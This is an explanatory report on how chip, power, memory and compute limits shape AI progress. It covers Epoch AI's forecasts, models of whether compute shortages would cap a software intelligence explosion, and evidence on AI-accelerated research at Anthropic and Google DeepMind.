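| Size of the largest training run | Chips, power, links between chips | The best model's ability |
| Number of research experiments | Chips a laboratory can spare | Algorithmic progress |
| Length of reasoning | Memory bandwidth and capacity | What a model can do before a deadline |
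| Number of users or agents | Memory, power, total chip supply | Effects on the economy |

More chips don't help all four uses equally. An agent that has to write 10 million tokens in sequence needs about 28 hours at 100 tokens per second. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many such agents, but each may still take 28 hours. The four uses also compete for the same chips, so a laboratory that gains users quickly may have less compute left for research.

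### Choosing a growth rate

Epoch AI's published growth rates look fairly similar over one year, but they diverge quickly:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Total 8-bit compute of the world's AI chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| World capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 97-fold |
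| Compute of the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 125-fold |

A forecast of how many agents the world could run in mid-2029 is more than five times as large if it extrapolates the growth in agent capacity instead of the growth in total compute. Agent capacity is the right measure, but Li's 4.6-fold rate is unlikely to last because it comes from a year in which newer chips rapidly became a larger share of the total.

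In the earlier invented example of old and new chips, agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the first year and 3.1-fold in the second. In a third year it would grow 2.8-fold, for a total of 39-fold over three years. That is less than half the 97-fold growth that three years at the first-year rate would give. Epoch AI's May 2026 model, which grows steadily at 3.4-fold a year, also gives 39-fold. Epoch AI reasoned that inference needs both arithmetic and bandwidth, so whichever grows more slowly eventually limits overall growth.

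The 5-fold rate for training runs has a similar problem. Training compute can outgrow the world's stock of chips only while the largest run uses a growing share of them or lasts longer. A company's computing power can likewise outgrow the world's total only while the company's share rises. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a company started with a tenth of the world's chips and grew 4-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would own all of them in just over five years.

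### The 2030 study

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates how large a training run could be by 2030 under each of four constraints.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | One developer gets 2 to 45 GW, spread over several US sites |
| Chips | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
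| Data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | Delays inside and between chips over a long run |

Taking the four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Extending the past trend gives the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 had used about 5×10^25 FLOP and growing 4-fold a year for six years multiplies that by about 4,000. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

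Epoch AI's forecast left little spare power for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster that needed about 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Meta's cluster, or 6 GW. Epoch AI also expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 GW, of which other uses would take 60 GW. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have 8 GW for that run.

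The data ceiling is high partly because, under the Chinchilla rule, a training run with 900 times the compute needs only 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web has about 30 times as much text as the largest known training sets, enough for a run of 8×10^28 FLOP without any images or video.

### How it looked in late 2026

| | Epoch AI's study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
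| Growth in compute of new chips | 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | About 1.1 GW by 2026 |
| American AI data centres, end of 2025 | About 6.5 GW | Roughly 7 GW |
| Largest known training run, mid-2025 | 2×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| Tightest limit on supply | Power | Memory |

The first row combines the study's growth in the number of chips, 30% to 100% a year, with its 44% yearly gain in speed per chip. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports actual growth in the upper half of the resulting range. The study's figure for American data centres comes from applying its central growth rate, 47% a year, to 3 GW at the end of 2023. The actual figure is a rougher estimate, based on The Decoder's report that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW in January 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI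 compute has gone to the United States since 2022.

The largest known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. It was about 2.5 times as large as the trend implied for its release date. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trend continued in 2026.

The study was least accurate about memory. It counted high-bandwidth memory as part of chip manufacturing and assumed that memory and packaging would grow at similar rates, but packaging grew faster and memory became the bottleneck.

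This mistake matters less for training than for serving users. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one laboratory could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. It had over 15 million at the start of 2026. If supply grows 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 100 million in about two years. Even if the memory shortage cut growth to 50% a year, supply would reach that level before the end of 2030. Memory limits matter more for serving users, because long conversations fill memory even when chips have plenty of arithmetic capacity to spare.

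The assumption that one run can take 80% of a company's compute looks more doubtful. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use another Epoch AI estimate to put training at only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, with the rest going to experiments. A company could stop its experiments for one enormous run, so the study that assumed 80% may still be right about what is feasible. As a prediction of what companies will do, its figure of 2×10^29 is probably several times too high unless chips turn out to be much more plentiful than the study needed.

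Training runs below the study's latency ceiling could also waste a lot of computing capacity. In separate work on data movement, Epoch AI found that chips could start to lose efficiency at 2×10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the size of the run considered feasible in the study, though larger batches might raise that threshold 150-fold.

The study did not predict whether companies would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would cost. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection.

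### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

A developer can do more training on the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Running for longer has a cost, because a laboratory that starts early is stuck with older methods and older chips. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date. If the laboratory trains for the last T years before that date, it gets an amount of effective compute proportional to:

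T × e^(−g × T)

A longer training run does more computation, but to finish by a fixed date it must start earlier, with older hardware and algorithms. Its effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where T is the length of the run in years and g is the yearly rate of progress in hardware and algorithms on a logarithmic scale. This is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

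Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on training run length is 6 to 14 months. At the present rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute is growing 5-fold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Over three years, compute would then grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

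This limit is soft because a developer can make up the difference with more chips. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting. But faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best length. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the formula would give less than five months.

### What if compute grows more slowly?

Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors usually want to see what one expansion earns before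 they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved that date to about 2035.

The estimate of a year is rough, and the same article says the true figure could be four months. There was no sign of the slowdown in the first year. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and by November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing 3-fold a year.

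Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out what a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

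growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, A the efficiency of the algorithms and E the compute used for experiments. The second equation means that more experiments bring faster progress, but that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each get a fixed share of research compute, it follows that:

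growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whose doubling time then rises from 7 months to 14.

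Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a time horizon 2.8 times as long.

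One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, meaning it succeeds at half of the tasks that take people a month. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, if progress runs at half speed from 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, but one due in 2032 arrives in 2036.

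The length of the delay depends on assumptions that the data can hardly settle. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the fit improved only from 95% to 97%, but the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Their test also covers only two model families, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

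Almost everything in AI grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, including staff and revenue. The growth rates of any two steady exponential trends have a constant ratio, even if neither trend causes the other. The claim that slower growth in compute would slow growth in the time horizon comes from the equations, and only an actual slowdown would test it.

A later paper, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, models a larger cut, which leaves a project with a tenth of the compute. It acknowledges that some of its simplifications underestimate the slowdown. For example, the model in effect applies better algorithms to training runs that have already finished, whereas a real developer has to use more compute to train with a better algorithm before benefiting from it.

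### Forecasts that count agents

Some forecasters also model inference. AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, included a compute supplement by Romeo Dean. He forecast that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He also forecast that the leading company could by then use about 6% of its compute to run roughly a million copies of its AI at about 50 times human thinking speed, partly because of chips designed for inference. Total compute is roughly on course to match his forecast, since 15 million H100-equivalents growing 2.6-fold a year from January 2026 would pass 100 million around the start of 2028. The number and speed of AI copies depend much more on memory and model size.

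*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI agents could run. It calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. By this estimate, two years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models of late 2026. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Epoch AI.

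In a forecast like this, a 20% shortfall in memory production means about 20% fewer agents. The choice of model matters far more, because it can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Li and Bye also warn that data centres may not be ready in time for all the chips.

The number of AI agents and their ability need separate forecasts because a hardware shortage can affect one without the other. For example, if memory production stalled in 2027, a laboratory could still train a better model but offer it to fewer customers.

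### Will the limits bend the trend?

Those who expect hardware to slow AI down can point to trends that have already slowed. The combined computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and 2.5-fold per year after that. Lengthening training runs gives developers only a one-time gain. There is also a precedent in processor clock speeds, which rose for decades, stalled at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and have risen only slowly since.

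*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, calls data movement the dominant bottleneck. It sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Chips' energy efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, hardware would provide only a factor of 29 over the ten years, and the remaining factor of 35 would have to come from elsewhere, such as better models and software.

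People who expect efficiency gains to overcome hardware limits also have a strong record. DeepSeek cut the cache its models need per token by a factor of hundreds in about two years. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, far faster than chips have improved. Packaging was the tightest limit on chip supply in early 2025, but that limit had begun to ease a year later. Computing kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled because chipmakers put more processors on each chip, and neural networks turned out to suit such hardware very well.

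The best models have also kept improving. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Although growth in chip sales had fallen sharply by then, the index shows no matching slowdown. But part of the rise may come from models using more tokens per answer, which worsens the hardware shortage.

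Predictions that a particular quantity would slow down have often been right, but AI progress as a whole has not slowed so far. Engineers usually get around a limit by using more of something else. Reasoning models, for example, raised scores through longer inference as well as larger training runs. It is therefore risky to forecast a plateau in the best scores from any single hardware limit. Hardware may still limit how many users providers can serve, because the workarounds often use more memory or tokens, which providers are short of.

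Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether algorithms would keep improving if compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the interval is very wide, at roughly 2- to 37-fold. The table uses their central figures to show what happens if compute growth halves. The last row is a new calculation from the same figures.

| What drives better algorithms | Fall in the growth rate of the time horizon | New doubling time |
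|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | 50% | 14 months |
| Experiments and researchers, with hiring unchanged | About 45% | About 13 months |
| Something that does not depend on compute | About 26% | About 9 months |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, argues that once AI does the research itself, a shortage of compute may not slow software progress until late in the process.

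Experiments could narrow the range. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates algorithmic improvements that appear only in the largest models from those that also appear in small ones. If the most valuable improvements work only at large scale, developers can't find or use them without more compute, and the first row is closer to the truth. If they also work in small models, developers could keep finding them on the chips they already have.

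## Would hardware limits slow AI that improves AI?

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers expect AI to take over the whole research process and speed it up sharply, while others see the models as one more software tool.

Even if AI could do everything a researcher does, hardware might still limit how fast AI improves. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then find still better algorithms. Progress might therefore keep accelerating without any new chips, which is known as a software intelligence explosion. But the researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and little computing power for experiments could produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

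### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second. That is enough for about 14 million to 570 million parallel streams of text at 35 tokens per second each.

An AI agent doing a researcher's work may need several streams at once for its sub-agents, and more to check its work or retry after a failure. Most of the chips are also serving customers, and the best models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6, the model used for the estimate.

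Suppose one laboratory has a tenth of this capacity and uses a tenth of its share for its own research. If its model needs four times as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6, it can run between 36,000 and 1.4 million streams. If replacing one researcher takes ten streams, that is equivalent to 3,600 to 140,000 researchers working 168 hours a week. These assumptions are invented. The lower end is more likely because research agents use long contexts, but even 3,600 would be a large research staff.

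Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done per hour as one person. People duplicate each other's work, and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast would be better than a team of ten.

However, running each stream faster reduces a rack's total output. The ideal GB300 rack could serve about 2,230 users of DeepSeek-V3 at 60 tokens per second each but only 72 at 600, which would cut its total output by two-thirds even without delays between chips.

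### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is:

research output = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily a laboratory can swap compute for labour. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the laboratory uses σ% more compute per unit of labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

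If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, no matter how many workers the laboratory adds or how clever they are.

If σ = 0.71, then ρ = −0.4. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, ten times the labour gives 10^−0.4 = 0.40. The average of 0.40 and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^−2.5 is 2.4, so research goes 2.4 times as fast. With unlimited labour, it goes 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7, times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

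| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

Epoch AI has argued that a software intelligence explosion would stall before algorithms became ten times as efficient. It based this on an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for American manufacturing. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

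### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one. They first worked out what an explosion would require. In their model:

speed of algorithmic progress = θ × A^φ × (research output)^λ

L = H + A × (inference compute) ÷ c

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, H is human labour, c is the compute needed to run one AI worker and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Raising A adds AI workers, who improve the algorithms further.

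If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, research output hits its ceiling, and progress explodes only when φ alone exceeds 1. They find a φ that high implausible, because discoveries would make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI workers.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the years they list add up to 25. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted towards computing.

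They did this in two ways:

- With raw compute as the input, σ came out at 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.
- With the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, σ came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

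The results differ because models kept growing. The price of one experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. If the true ratio was a different constant, the estimates of σ would not change. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The second version's almost perfect fit to the data is also partly automatic, since training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

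### How laboratories divide their chips

Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of one third from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai used less than 30% of their research and development compute for final training runs, which matches its earlier finding for OpenAI. Everything else, including experiments, therefore used more than twice as much compute as the final runs. The two sources may define training differently, since a laboratory can train many models that it never releases.

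Serving customers takes a further share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on serving. If final training took 30% of the remaining $5 billion, about $3.5 billion was left for experiments and other research. Moving every chip from customers to this work would have increased its computing by less than 60%, and the company could do it only once.

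AI researchers would also need a share of the laboratory's chips, which could otherwise run experiments. If σ is below 1 and better memory or software lets each AI researcher run on fewer chips, the formula implies that the laboratory should give a larger share of its chips to experiments, since it already has plenty of labour. More efficient inference would still speed up research, but much of the benefit would come from the chips it frees for experiments.

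Reliance on human work could also slow research before a lack of chips does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments and looks only at when AI can replace human thinking. In its model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, so the tasks only humans can do slow down the rest.

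### The case against a low ceiling

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that estimates from factories overstate how much compute would limit progress. In the settings they come from, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of σ move closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

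Factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee. Their median guess was six times as fast as with a staff of median employees.

Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

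That answer is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out a moderate bottleneck. The number of researchers grew over the same decade, and the additional researchers may have made up for some of the missing experiments. Also, experiments on small models help only with improvements that carry over to large ones.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress at least tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, by designing better experiments, stopping failed ones early and improving every part of the software. He bases this estimate on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. The ceiling also depends on the weight γ, which he sets at 0.5. With the elasticity σ at 0.71, lowering γ to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 20, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4.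 A ceiling that seems too low may therefore mean that γ is wrong rather than σ.

He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a range in which compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Anthropic's speed-up

The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration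 at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

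Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates how much extra labour a doubling would take:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour. The required increase in labour is then about four- to ninefold.
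3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure by now may be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold, which is close to that.

These figures are almost as consistent with a hard ceiling on research speed as with no ceiling. In the table above, ten times the labour speeds up research 3.2-fold if σ is 1, which implies no ceiling, and 2.4-fold if σ is 0.71, which implies a ceiling of less than six times the old speed. Cotra requires only a two- to threefold speedup, so a laboratory could double its pace and still face that ceiling.

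More compute may also explain part of the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The paper's formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs rose by the same factor above their earlier trends, compute would account for 45% of the speed-up. However, only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration, and compute was already growing quickly before October 2025.

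The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

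### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind seemed to give two different answers within two months. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating parts of the work, with humans still involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the comments to the Financial Times.

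Both statements could be true. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a project and waiting for experiments takes 60%, writing the code ten times as fast makes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. An engineer would notice a huge improvement, while an index of the laboratory's overall progress might show little.

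The October finding probably deserves more weight because it comes from a published assessment of the risks of automating AI research. Kavukcuoglu gave no measured speed-up, and Google competes on the quality of its models, so it has a reason to stress how well they work. But he spoke after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, so the pace may have changed since the report.

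Google's spending makes the cause of any speed-up hard to isolate. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a laboratory that gains both AI labour and compute would speed up at any value of σ. A clearer test would be a laboratory whose AI workforce grows while its research compute stays the same. With equal weights on labour and compute, going from 10 to 100 times the original labour would raise its research speed from 3.2 to 10 times the original if σ is 1, but only from 2.4 to 3.9 times if σ is 0.71.
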